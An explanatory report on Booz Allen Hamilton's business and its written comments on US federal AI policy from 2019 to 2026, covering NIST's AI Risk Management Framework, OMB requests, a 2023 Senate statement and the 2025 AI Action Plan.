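# Booz Allen Hamilton's comments on US federal AI policy, 2019 to 2026

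## What Booz Allen sells to the government and how federal agencies ask for comments

Booz Allen Hamilton is an American technology and consulting company based in McLean, Virginia. Nearly all of its work is for the US federal government, and a growing part of that work involves artificial intelligence. Since 2019 the company has also given the government written advice on AI policy. It sent some of this advice as comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes US technical standards. Its most recent advice came in papers on cyber policy, defence purchasing and AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and other software to carry out tasks in several steps with limited human direction.

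### The company in figures

According to Booz Allen's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, the company had revenue of $11.2 billion in the year to March 31, 2026. About 98% of that came from US government agencies, the same share as in each of the two previous years. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone supplied 10%. At the end of March the company employed about 31,500 people, roughly 77% of whom reported holding a security clearance.

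Booz Allen has been shrinking. Quartz (2026) described the 6.4% fall in its annual revenue as the sharpest in recent memory and linked it to slow federal procurement. Booz Allen's latest *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports revenue of $2.80 billion from April to June 2026, down from $2.92 billion in the same months of 2025. Staff numbers fell from 35,800 in March 2025 (Booz Allen, 2025) to about 30,900 by the end of June 2026.

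The company's fiscal years end on March 31. Over the last three, its revenue broke down as follows.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $10.66bn | $11.98bn | $11.22bn |
| Defence customers | $5.06bn | $5.94bn | $6.07bn |
| Intelligence customers | $1.76bn | $1.87bn | $1.90bn |
| Civil and commercial customers | $3.84bn | $4.17bn | $3.25bn |
| Share from cost contracts | 55% | 57% | 59% |
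| Share from hourly-rate contracts | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| Share from fixed-price contracts | 21% | 20% | 19% |

All of last year's revenue decline came from civil and commercial work, where revenue fell by more than a fifth. Revenue from defence and intelligence work grew slightly and now makes up over 70% of the total. Booz Allen therefore depends increasingly on the military and the intelligence agencies for its income, although it comments on AI policy for the whole government.

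The lower half of the table is relevant to the company's later requests about purchasing. A cost contract repays a supplier's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top, and therefore requires detailed accounting and audits. A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the supplier. Booz Allen earns most of its money from cost contracts, and the audits can take many years. In March 2026, its claimed costs for every year after fiscal 2011 were still open to audit or final settlement, and it had set aside $248 million for reimbursements it might not be able to keep.

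### What the company does with AI

Booz Allen describes itself as the number-one provider of AI services to the US government. The ranking comes from GovWin, a market research service owned by the software company Deltek. GovWin's analysts compared contractors by AI-related contract obligations, the sums the government has legally committed to pay, and put Booz Allen first for fiscal years 2022 to 2024. They also found that Booz Allen worked for seven federal departments in those years, more than any other leading contractor did.

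The GovWin ranking counts money committed, so it doesn't measure how well the systems worked. It also depends on which contracts an analyst labels as AI, which is hard to decide when a large software project has one AI component. The count stops in September 2024, at the end of the federal fiscal year. The market has changed since then, and *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports significant growth in federal AI contracts. Booz Allen may well still be first, but the ranking doesn't show whether it is.

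In its annual report, Booz Allen counts about 400 active AI projects. Most of what it offers is services that help agencies use AI models, many of which other companies built. An agency that wants to use a commercial language model on sensitive files needs someone to connect the model to its data and older software, adapt it to the task, and get it running on a network that meets government security rules. The system also needs protection from attacks. Those Booz Allen lists include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The system must also be tested for wrong or biased answers before officials rely on it.

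The company makes products of its own, including Vellox, a set of cyber-defence tools that use models trained on the methods of real attackers. But it also relies heavily on partners, and those it names include the cloud provider Amazon Web Services and the defence start-up Shield AI. In June 2026, Lyons-Burt (2026) reported in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* that the company had partnered with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for defence and national security work.

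Booz Allen tells its investors that this dependence is a risk. It checks the outside developers it uses but cannot control how they build or maintain their models. A price rise, a licensing restriction or an interruption in access could leave it unable to deliver its AI services competitively, or at all. It therefore has reason to care about government policy towards model developers, even where that policy does not mention contractors.

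Outsiders can learn little about the individual federal projects, because Booz Allen's annual report does not describe the 400 one by one and a substantial part of the company's revenue comes from contracts that are classified or under other security restrictions. One published study gives some idea of the work, though the company does not say it was done for a particular agency. Booz Allen (2026) announced a study of four Chinese AI models and one American model that programmers use to write and check software. In more than 2,800 trials, its staff compared the quality and security of the code and the behaviour of the models. They used the company's own testing platform, so the study shows what Booz Allen can do for a customer as well as providing evidence about the models.

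### How a request for information works

Booz Allen has given much of its advice to the government by responding to requests for information (RFIs). An RFI is a published notice in which an agency invites written comments before it decides on a policy, though the agency does not have to follow them.

The agency first writes the notice, which normally appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of official announcements. The notice describes what the agency is considering and usually lists questions, which can be broad ("what should the government's priorities be?") or quite technical. It also gives an address for replies and a deadline, often a month or two away. Agencies sometimes extend the deadline if enough people complain that it is too short.

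Anyone may then submit comments, including individuals, non-experts and people who aren't American. Some commenters answer each question in turn, and others ignore the questions and write about what they choose. A large contractor can assign staff and lawyers to write its comments, while a private citizen can send a single paragraph.

After the deadline, the agency usually publishes the comments it received. NIST did so for the first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework. That was a comment round on an existing draft rather than an RFI, but publication works in much the same way. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 entries. The list includes Booz Allen, competitors such as Accenture, model developers such as Google and OpenAI, the German government's information security office, a firm called H&A Luxury Group, the Recording Industry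 Association of America and two anonymous commenters.

Finally, the agency's staff read the comments and either write their document or decide not to. They don't have to answer each comment or explain why they rejected a suggestion, which makes influence very hard to trace. When 90 parties comment, several will ask for the same thing, and officials may have planned to do it already. If a request from Booz Allen appears in the final text, that shows the company and the government agreed, but not that the company's letter was the reason.

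A *proposed rule* has much stronger legal consequences than an RFI. The agency publishes a draft regulation, or at least its substance, for public comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal rulemaking, the agency must consider the comments and explain the basis of its final rule. It must also respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. Once final, the rule has the force of law. With an RFI, there is generally no draft to criticize and no final rule to challenge in court, so commenters can only try to persuade the agency.

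An agency can ask for informal comments before it starts formal rulemaking. The current overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, is following this order. According to Booz Allen, the council responsible for the regulation substantially completed the first phase in September 2025, and officials asked for feedback. Formal rulemaking comes next.

Agencies also issue RFIs when they are considering a purchase, to find out which companies could do a certain job. A draft request for proposals, a final request and a contract award may follow. Booz Allen answers both kinds of RFI because it comments on policy and bids for work. Its replies to purchasing RFIs are early steps in a sale, separate from its comments on policy.

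### What OSTP, NIST and OMB produce

Three bodies matter most for the company's AI comments, and they have quite different powers.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across the government. It led the writing of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025 after a public request for comments. Such a plan sets out what the administration wants and which agencies should do it. It does not oblige a company to do anything without an executive order, a regulation, a contract clause, or money from Congress.

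NIST writes standards and guidance. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, first issued in January 2023, divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (work out where and how a system will be used and what could go wrong), *measure* (test for those problems) and *manage* (act on the results).

NIST's guidance is voluntary unless someone with authority requires it. Defence contracts, for example, require Booz Allen's networks to meet security controls from certain NIST publications, and the company can lose a contract if it falls short. A supplier that comments on a NIST document may therefore be commenting on its own future obligations or on what its customers will later buy.

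The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Its memoranda set binding rules for how agencies use and buy AI. The rules apply to contractors only indirectly, when agencies write the new requirements into their contracts. That distinction matters little for Booz Allen, which gets 98% of its revenue from those agencies. The company warns investors that procurement directives and agency guidance may force it to change how it develops, governs and sells AI.

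### The company's interest in its own advice

Booz Allen has a conflict of interest when it comments on AI policy because it advises the government on rules that shape demand for its own services. If agencies must test AI systems more thoroughly or secure them to a higher standard, they will pay someone to do it, and Booz Allen sells both services. Booz Allen also lists three companies in this area among the holdings of its $100 million venture capital arm: Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance; HiddenLayer, which protects AI models from attack; and Reality Defender, which detects deepfakes. Stricter federal requirements could bring customers to all three.

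The company also has practical experience that many officials lack. Its engineers have put AI systems into old government networks in several departments at once, under security rules that most commercial developers never face. A contractor with 400 projects sees many more failures than an official in one agency does, and can tell a standards writer when a requirement that looks sensible would be impossible to carry out on a classified network. It would be a mistake to dismiss such advice because the adviser profits.

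Under federal purchasing rules on organisational conflicts of interest, an agency may bar a contractor from a competition if the contractor helped set the competition's "ground rules", had unfair access to non-public information, or could not be objective in its work. These rules apply to contracts and don't stop a company from sending a public comment on general policy. The main safeguard for such comments is that everyone can read them and see who signed them. Booz Allen tells investors that tighter conflict-of-interest rules could limit its ability to compete.

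Booz Allen's interests do not always favor more regulation, and they are mixed on purchasing. The company supports the administration's push for fixed-price contracts tied to a specific outcome, which it believes save the government money. It acknowledges that these contracts generally offer it higher margins, though it risks having to cover any cost overrun. It is warier of Other Transaction Authority, a legal power that lets some agencies make agreements outside most ordinary procurement rules, because wider use could bring in new competitors and push prices down. A request from Booz Allen to make that power easier to use would therefore be better evidence of disinterested advice than a request for more AI testing.

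## Comments to NIST and OMB on standards and risk, 2019 to 2024

In July 2019, NIST was seeking comments on a draft plan for the federal government's role in writing technical standards for AI. Booz Allen Hamilton replied on July 19 with a five-page letter, *Response to U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). The company approved of the draft as a first step but asked for more specific actions.

### The 2019 comments on AI standards

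Booz Allen mainly complained that federal agencies were building AI separately, so teams with similar missions were developing tools that they could not share and that the government would have to use for years. The company asked NIST to concentrate on *horizontal* standards, which apply in every sector, and to leave agencies to coordinate *vertical* ones for their own fields. Common standards would help a contractor with customers in many departments by letting it reuse more of its work. They could also reduce its sales, since agencies could borrow each other's tools instead of paying for new ones.

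The company wanted standards for recording the *provenance* of training data, or where the data came from, which it presented as a defence against data poisoning. With a provenance record, a developer can reject data from unknown sources and trace a fault to its origin. The record is less useful if an attacker has corrupted a trusted source.

Many open-source licences forbid using data where the results will stay secret, which rules out a good deal of government work, so Booz Allen suggested letting people search for datasets by licence. It also wanted NIST to start with data for fields where agencies were already investing in AI, such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

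Because nobody could fully explain why many AI models reached a particular conclusion, Booz Allen proposed that developers first make their systems auditable, so that an inspector could see what went into a decision. The audit trail would record the model's origin, training method, accuracy, date of last adjustment, and training data sources. Ideally, an inspector could consult this record when the model produced an answer. NIST's draft had mentioned separate auditing tools, but Booz Allen thought developers should build auditing into the system and keep separate tools for independent checks.

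An audit trail of this kind is much easier to produce than an explanation. It can show that version 3 of a model, trained on a certain set of medical records, recommended a treatment, but not why the model preferred that treatment. Booz Allen called auditability a first step and conceded that private developers might have little incentive to provide it. It said NIST should work with industry to find out whether customers would value trustworthy AI enough for developers to pursue it on their own.

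The company criticised the draft most on security. It said none of the characteristics NIST listed for good standards dealt specifically with systems that can withstand deliberate attacks, and it asked NIST to involve industry in research on defences.

An addendum, Booz Allen Hamilton's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), turned the letter into eight proposed changes. NIST's form required specific replacement text, but in all eight rows Booz Allen told NIST to "add language" on a subject and left most of the drafting to the agency, even though the company's chief criticism was a lack of specificity. Booz Allen also went further in the addendum than in the letter's closing recommendations, asking for standards that require auditability rather than research into it. NIST alone could not have made auditability compulsory.

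### The 2021 response and its four pillars

Two years later, NIST began work on what became the AI Risk Management Framework. In a notice of July 29, 2021, NIST (2021) invited comments and promised an open process based on consensus. In its reply, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Booz Allen Hamilton mostly described how it manages AI risk itself, under four headings it called pillars, rather than going through what NIST should change or add, as it had in its 2019 letter.

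The first pillar is *responsible AI*. Booz Allen argued that qualities such as fairness and reliability mean little until someone asks whom a system will affect. It recommended that organisations assess the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental effects on different groups, and repeat the assessment over time. It also recommended that they write principles based on their own values and check that these work in practice. In the company's example, an organisation that values inclusivity adopts the principle that every AI team should be "meaningfully diverse", with members of different backgrounds, skills and ways of thinking.

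*AI readiness*, the second pillar, is mainly about training. Leaders without a technical background need to know enough to talk to engineers, and the people who will use a system should help design it. Booz Allen described a training programme it had built for a federal health agency, with more than 220 course options and over 500 participants. It called the programme a success based on participation and a survey, neither of which shows whether the agency used AI better afterwards.

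The third pillar, *management of AI risk*, contains the four-part governance process.

1. **Mission.** Before choosing any AI, technical staff and experts on benefits agree on what the system is for. Their definition lets the agency set limits and notice later if the system drifts away from its purpose.
2. **Assessment.** A governing body sets milestones, thresholds and controls. It looks for bias in the data and in the design process, and for ordinary technical risks such as poor data or inadequate computing equipment.
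3. **Applied governance.** The governing body keeps watching the system in use. Booz Allen warned that a lack of monitoring produces "rogue AI", by which it meant simply a system that doesn't work as intended.
4. **Compliance.** Someone verifies that the project really met its milestones and passed its tests, so that the agency can catch unauthorised changes.

The controls tighten as a project advances. In early research, experts review the team's plans for reducing bias and offer advice. Before the system goes into regular use, the governing body may have to give formal approval, and it can refuse. This lets experiments that affect nobody move quickly, with stricter checks for systems that decide real claims. The weakness is that a trial can start to affect real people before anyone calls it a production system. Booz Allen did not say how an organisation should decide when a project has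 moved from trial to production.

The fourth pillar, *operationalizing AI*, covers the engineering needed to move a model from a trial into daily use. Under this pillar, Booz Allen presented AIOps, its published method for building and maintaining AI systems, and a "reference architecture", a blueprint of the parts an AI platform needs. The architecture includes data delivery, model training, security, and monitoring for falling performance. The company said it had developed the architecture through more than 120 federal AI projects.

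Booz Allen told NIST that its governance process and architecture offered "something new and valuable". MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte had pointed NIST to principles in existing frameworks, including two of NIST's own, while Booz Allen had presented its own framework. Booz Allen had an obvious reason to do so, because if NIST had built its guidance around the company's methods, the company could have told customers that it already followed the national framework, and its competitors would have had to catch up. But NIST had asked how organisations manage AI risk, and a contractor with many projects could hardly answer without describing its own practice.

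The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published on March 17, 2022, was organised around the functions map, measure, manage and govern rather than the four pillars. It did include several of Booz Allen's broader themes, such as staff training, attention to an organisation's mission, and decisions by teams with varied backgrounds and disciplines. These themes were so common in discussions of AI ethics that the overlap is very weak evidence that either organisation influenced the other.

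### The 2022 comments and the final framework

Booz Allen's requests from April 2022 are easier to trace because they concern particular lines of the draft. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022) is short and favourable. The company answered five of NIST's questions with a plain "yes", agreeing among other things that the draft covered AI risks properly and was flexible enough to last. It also advised organisations that already had a risk process to add AI controls to it, as Booz Allen had done, rather than start again.

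It then suggested a few changes. The table compares them with the first draft and with NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the final framework.

| Booz Allen's request | First draft, March 2022 | Final framework, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A subcategory for defining risk thresholds | A line on determining risk tolerances, and a separate passage on thresholds | MAP 1.5: organisations determine and document their risk tolerances |
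| A reason why defining a system's task helps to manage risk | A line on defining the task, with no reason | MAP 2.1: a fuller line on defining tasks and methods, with no reason |
| A subcategory for frequent inventories of AI projects | None | GOVERN 1.6: organisations have mechanisms to inventory AI systems |
| Less use of the term "supply chain" | Risks from "supply chain issues, including third-party software and data" | GOVERN 6: risks and benefits from "third-party software and data and other supply chain issues" |
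| Worked examples by sector | Plans for a practice guide with examples, and for profiles of particular uses | An online playbook of suggested actions |

Most of what Booz Allen requested on thresholds was already in the draft. A threshold is the point at which a problem triggers a response. Avanade, another consulting company, gave an example in its notes on NIST's draft. If a customer-service chatbot makes people angry, the company can count how many customers a day ask for a human instead, and a manager might start a review when the count reaches 20. A risk tolerance is the broader judgment of how much risk is acceptable. NIST treated the two as closely related and left each organisation, industry or regulator to set its own. The draft's map function already included a line on tolerances, exactly where Booz Allen suggested adding one on thresholds. In the final version, NIST specified that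 the tolerances were those of the organisation and that it should document them.

Of Booz Allen's requests, the one for an AI inventory most closely matches what NIST published. Booz Allen pointed out that separate teams within one organisation often develop AI, which makes it hard for managers to govern systems they may not know about. It asked NIST to add a regular inventory to the first category of the govern function, and NIST included an inventory there as GOVERN 1.6 in January 2023. NIST left out Booz Allen's word "frequently" and let organisations decide how many resources to give the inventory according to their risk priorities.

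The timing makes this match less impressive. NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022), dated August 18, still had no inventory, although Booz Allen had asked for one in a comment period that ended in April. NIST added it only after another round of comments, which closed on September 29. The idea also wasn't Booz Allen's alone. In a footnote, the company cited a paper by ARIS, an AI risk and security working group, on the need for AI inventories. And in 2021 Andrew Clark, chief technology officer of the AI company Monitaur, had told NIST that the greatest challenge in managing AI risk was the lack of a central system for governing all of an organisation's models. Such a system would need an inventory of those models.

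The timing fits better for "supply chain", though the request was smaller. Booz Allen thought the term would confuse readers because it means different things in different professions. It proposed deleting the term from one line and rewording another, but its reworded sentence still began by saying that governance should address supply chains. By August, NIST had changed the first of these lines to put third-party software and data ahead of "other supply chain issues". In the final version, NIST also dropped the term from its introduction to the govern function.

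Booz Allen wanted examples of how an organisation would apply the framework in fields such as health, aviation and agriculture. NIST had already said that its practice guide would contain examples, and other commenters wanted them too. Researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley expected the guide to cover a wide array of pitfalls and remedies. In August, NIST described profiles that would each adapt the framework to a single use. It suggested hiring and fair housing as subjects, which Booz Allen had not listed.

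None of this proves that Booz Allen changed the framework, and other commenters could make similar claims. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told NIST that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft. Sheh, Geappen and Dietman, who commented together, were encouraged to find their own and other people's suggestions in it. The inventory doesn't include stronger evidence, such as a note by NIST's staff or an unusual phrase that appeared in one company's letter and then in the framework. Booz Allen probably added some support for an idea that others were already discussing.

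NIST is now revising the framework, so these provisions may change.

### The OMB and NIST consultations of 2023 and 2024

Booz Allen has no known filing in OMB's 2023 consultation on how agencies use AI, OMB's 2024 request on buying AI, or NIST's winter 2023–24 request under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety.

OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) directly concerned the company's business. OMB issued it on March 29 together with new rules for agencies' use of AI. It contained ten questions, and commenters had a month to reply in no more than eight pages. OMB asked which tests suppliers should carry out and which agencies should do themselves, and how much of their data, code and documentation suppliers should hand over. It also asked how agencies could avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and how to tie payment for AI to its performance.

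In July 2024, OMB discussed the replies with industry. According to the White House (2024), the participants included trade associations and large and small AI suppliers. They saw value in standard contract language but wanted agencies to be able to adapt it to different uses. The White House did not name the companies, so its account doesn't show whether Booz Allen took part.

### Rozanski's 2023 statement to the Senate

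Booz Allen did give its views to Congress in this period. On December 6, 2023, its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, took part in a forum on AI and national security that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had organised with three other senators. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Rozanski wrote that competition between great powers "demands speed in the adoption of AI" throughout national security.

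Rozanski's first recommendation was that Congress direct and fund trials of generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and then its wider adoption. Rozanski suggested starting with repetitive office work, intelligence reports and software. Rozanski reasoned that even small productivity gains could save billions of dollars a year in organisations as large as federal agencies, but did not estimate how large the gains would be. Rozanski thought a fourth possible use, helping commanders make decisions, needed more experiments before it would be ready for deployment. This was a notable concession because Booz Allen earns most of its revenue from defence and intelligence customers.

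Rozanski next urged Congress to have federal departments bring together behavioural scientists, engineers, roboticists and responsible AI specialists to study how to control teams of people and machines and how to get the most out of them. Such teams can behave in ways that nobody would predict by studying the person or the machine alone, and Rozanski considered this one of the most neglected research subjects in national security.

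Finally, Rozanski predicted that testing would be the biggest bottleneck in buying new AI systems. He said the Defence Department's testing offices would have to approve many AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and needed guidance and money from Congress to prepare. More money for testing could bring Booz Allen work, and so could the trials of generative AI. The company also ran Advana, the Defence Department's main data platform, which had more than 100,000 users. Rozanski described it as the foundation of the department's work on AI. Still, the warning about testing was sensible, because if the testers can't keep up, the military must either wait for useful systems or field them without knowing how they will behave.

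In 2019, Booz Allen had been worried about attacks on AI but described the risks as relatively low, because organisations were still struggling to deploy it. In his statement, Rozanski told senators that states had already carried out successful attacks on AI models in use. He listed five threats: poisoning, malware, evasion (inputs designed to fool a model), inversion (working backwards from a model's answers to the data behind them) and theft.

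In its 2021 response to NIST, Booz Allen put ethics first and repeatedly recommended diverse teams as a way to reduce bias and keep projects useful to the people they served. In 2023, Rozanski gave ethics one sentence, about balancing it with technological progress, and used "diverse" to describe the research communities that should study human-machine teams. The different audiences partly explain this change, since NIST had asked about managing risk and the senators had asked about military capabilities. The company's concern with speed predated 2023. It had told NIST in 2019 that shared tools would help agencies carry out their missions faster, and in 2021 it had warned of adversaries "determined to displace US technological dominance at all costs".

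## The AI Action Plan: the 2025 request and the company's reaction

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan and put his science adviser, his "AI and crypto czar" and his national security adviser in charge of it. OSTP then asked the public what the plan should contain.

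### The request of February 2025

The National Science Foundation published OSTP's request in the *Federal Register* on February 6 as *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, collected the replies. OMB had asked industry ten questions the year before, but OSTP essentially asked only which policy actions deserved the highest priority. It suggested 20 topics, including chips, energy, procurement, cybersecurity and the explainability of AI models, and encouraged people to propose concrete actions.

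The request's stated aims were to sustain American "dominance" in AI and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies, so anyone who wanted stricter rules had to argue against its premise.

Each person or organisation could send one response of up to 15 pages by March 15, a little over five weeks later. Every response had to state that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution". OSTP could therefore copy a company's proposal into the plan without credit, and outsiders could detect this only by comparing the two texts.

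After removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions, NITRD published 10,068 responses. According to a later Federal Register notice (2025), officials would also consider them when updating the government's strategic plan for AI research. No response from Booz Allen is known, though the company may have sent one.

Most of the replies had little to do with federal contracting. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 93% came from individuals, most of whom wrote a few hostile lines about AI and copyright. The institute found 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations, 476 of them about government procurement. Common requests were faster security approval of AI products, contracts that pay for outcomes, ordinary commercial licence terms, and standard ways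 to test models before buying them.

The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group with more than 1,700 corporate members, asked for several of these things in its letter (NDIA, 2025). It complained that security approval could take more than a year and that companies needed an agency sponsor to begin the process. It wanted companies to be able to start on their own. It also urged agencies to buy complete systems "tied to clear mission outcomes" instead of separate AI tools, and to use every available model by default, with security precautions for risky foreign ones.

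NDIA also asked for more use of Other Transaction Authority. Booz Allen is warier of it, so the association's letter is not a reliable guide to the company's views.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI to test part of the concern, held by some critics of industry lobbying, that companies gain control over regulators by flooding them with technical information. It found little support for the view that public comments alone give industry this kind of control. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study counted citations and references, which is a poor measure of what a contractor can offer, because a company like Booz Allen mostly knows things from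 its own projects and may have no published source to cite.

### What the plan asks agencies to do

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. *US Administration Rolls Out 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts more than 90 policy actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment*, found that the plan and three executive orders from the same month stressed buying and deploying AI quickly across the government.

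The table lists some of the actions that matter most to a federal AI contractor. It is based on the text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

| Subject | Action | Agency in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Agency adoption | Access to frontier language models, and training, for all staff whose work could benefit | Every agency |
| Agency adoption | Trials of AI in services to the public | OMB, with a group of agencies |
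| Procurement | A "toolbox" that lets any agency choose among several models | General Services Administration (GSA), with OMB |
| Procurement | A programme for moving AI tools from one agency to another | GSA |
| Defence adoption | A list of tasks to automate first | Defence Department |
| Defence adoption | A virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems | Defence Department |
| Security | A centre for sharing warnings about threats to AI in critical infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security |
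| Security | A standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Incident response | Standards and equipment that prepare response teams for AI failures | NIST |
| Evaluation | Guidelines that help agencies test AI systems themselves | NIST |
| Evaluation | Secure sites for trying out AI in realistic conditions | Department of Energy and National Science Foundation |

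The order to give staff access to frontier models, the most capable ones available, should create plenty of work for companies that install and adapt them, but the toolbox could reduce that work. GSA handles much of the government's shared purchasing, and if an official can choose an approved model from its toolbox, the agency may not need a contractor for simple jobs such as summarising documents. The agency would still need help connecting a model to old software or classified data, which is the kind of work Booz Allen emphasises.

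GSA's programme for sharing tools addresses the complaint in Booz Allen's 2019 letter that agencies were building AI separately. The White House also wanted agencies to see a catalogue of each other's AI uses. The plan came six years after the letter, and duplicated software is a long-standing government problem, so the match isn't evidence that the letter influenced the plan.

One purchasing condition in the plan could affect Booz Allen through its suppliers. The White House wanted agencies to contract with developers of frontier language models only if their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan contains no test for such bias and assigns no particular agency to apply one. If officials decided that a developer did not meet the condition, Booz Allen could have to replace that developer's model in a federal project.

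The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This was a move away from the diversity advice Booz Allen had given NIST in 2021.

The White House wanted the Defence Department to have a quicker way to examine routine work and decide what to automate. Once AI could do a task successfully, the department was to make the change permanent as soon as practicable. Booz Allen could earn money by automating these tasks, but it could also lose revenue because it bills for part of its work by the hour. Whether it gains overall depends on how many of the automated tasks its own staff now perform.

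The department would begin work on the virtual proving ground by deciding what technology, sites, security and resources it needed. This would start to address the testing bottleneck that Rozanski had warned senators about in 2023. But a proving ground needs money and testers, and the plan could not supply a budget.

The plan gives security much more attention than did the NIST draft that Booz Allen criticised in 2019. The White House named data poisoning as a threat and called for systems that can detect changes in their own performance and warn of possible attacks. The assurance standard for intelligence agencies may matter more to the company than general guidance, because those agencies could require it in their contracts.

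The incident response measures concern what officials do after an AI system fails or is attacked. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already maintains playbooks, or step-by-step instructions, for federal agencies to use in cyber incidents. The White House wanted these playbooks to cover AI and to require an agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation where appropriate. Each agency would then update its own playbook. NIST would also work with industry on standards and portable equipment for response teams.

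Under the plan, NIST would help agencies test AI for their own missions and for compliance with existing law, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. An agency without specialists might pay Booz Allen to do the testing, but one that trained its own staff could check the company's claims about a system. That would be better for taxpayers, though the company might be less comfortable with it.

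The White House admitted that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Booz Allen had proposed audit trails in 2019. The plan instead calls for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research agency. The two approaches are compatible, but an agency could require an audit trail in its next contract, while the research may take years to produce anything usable.

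### Statements by Booz Allen and its competitors

The day after OSTP's request appeared, Rozanski (2025) wrote in *AI can't wait*, an opinion article for Fox News, that Booz Allen was "fully aligned" with the vision in Trump's recent executive order on AI. He was answering a *New York Times* article that had called the rush to AI a threat to national security.

He argued that China was catching up and that a lost lead would be hard to regain. He said Chinese companies pass their best technology straight to the military, and state-backed investors keep projects from getting stuck in "pilot purgatory", trials that never lead to regular use. He added that China builds on stolen American technology and has far less AI governance. He concluded that the United States must do in two years what would take a decade under current processes.

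This is a reasonable argument for removing delays that don't improve safety or reliability, but a weaker one for speed in general, because a system that fails in combat doesn't help a commander even if it arrives early. Rozanski called for "responsible" use, but he didn't name any process the government should change or give any advice on testing. He had given both subjects more attention in his 2023 Senate statement. In December 2025, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as still describing AI as a race that one country would win, though he also warned about what bad actors could do with AI in cyberattacks.

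Booz Allen Hamilton reacted to the plan itself with a brief post on X. The company applauded the plan's release, called AI a "strategic imperative" and said it was ready to help America win. The post's opening lines do not mention any of the plan's provisions, nor do they discuss testing, security or the terms on which agencies buy AI, all of which the company knows well. The post was more useful as a show of support than as advice, though social media leaves little room for detail.

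A company of Booz Allen's size has more ways to reach officials than public comments. Its posts on X also show that Rozanski attended a meeting of the White House Task Force on AI Education and spoke with Trump at the Kennedy Center. The posts don't show whether federal AI policy came up on either occasion.

Other organisations suggested that they had helped to shape the plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the plan's release, collected dozens of tributes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. A wholesalers' association said that the plan reflected several of its own recommendations. Booz Allen made no such claim in the opening of its post.

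Two of Booz Allen's competitors wrote at greater length. Guidehouse (2025), also a consulting company with many government clients, praised the plan on July 30 but warned that deregulation should not come at the expense of trustworthy results. It wanted AI systems in critical fields to be ready for an audit, protect privacy and have less bias before anyone used them. Booz Allen told NIST something similar in 2021. Guidehouse also credited the plan with proposing a "national AI Production Board", but the plan's sections on innovation and infrastructure do not mention one.

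GDIT, the IT business of the defence company General Dynamics, was more enthusiastic about deregulation. It welcomed the shift "from regulation to innovation" and said removing what the White House saw as excessive testing and evaluation would encourage growth. It also stressed privacy, trust and training, and predicted that the largest group of AI workers would be people who simply use tools such as ChatGPT during their day.

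Each company praised the part of the agenda that suited its business. Guidehouse warned about trust, a concern that its compliance and oversight services address. GDIT builds and installs AI systems, which it could sell faster under fewer rules. Booz Allen does both kinds of work, and its post was general enough to fit either.

### Contract reviews and new buying rules

All three companies had reason to stay on good terms with the administration. Earlier in 2025, GSA had told agencies to review their contracts with ten large consulting companies, including Booz Allen, Guidehouse and GDIT. A contractor in that position is unlikely to attack a presidential plan in public, so its praise is weak evidence of what its experts thought of individual provisions.

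In April 2025, before the plan came out, OMB replaced the Biden administration's memoranda with two new ones, on how agencies use AI and how they buy it. It kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, meaning those that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. In the plan, the White House credited OMB with reducing "onerous rules". The memoranda affected contractors more immediately than the plan did because agencies had to follow them.

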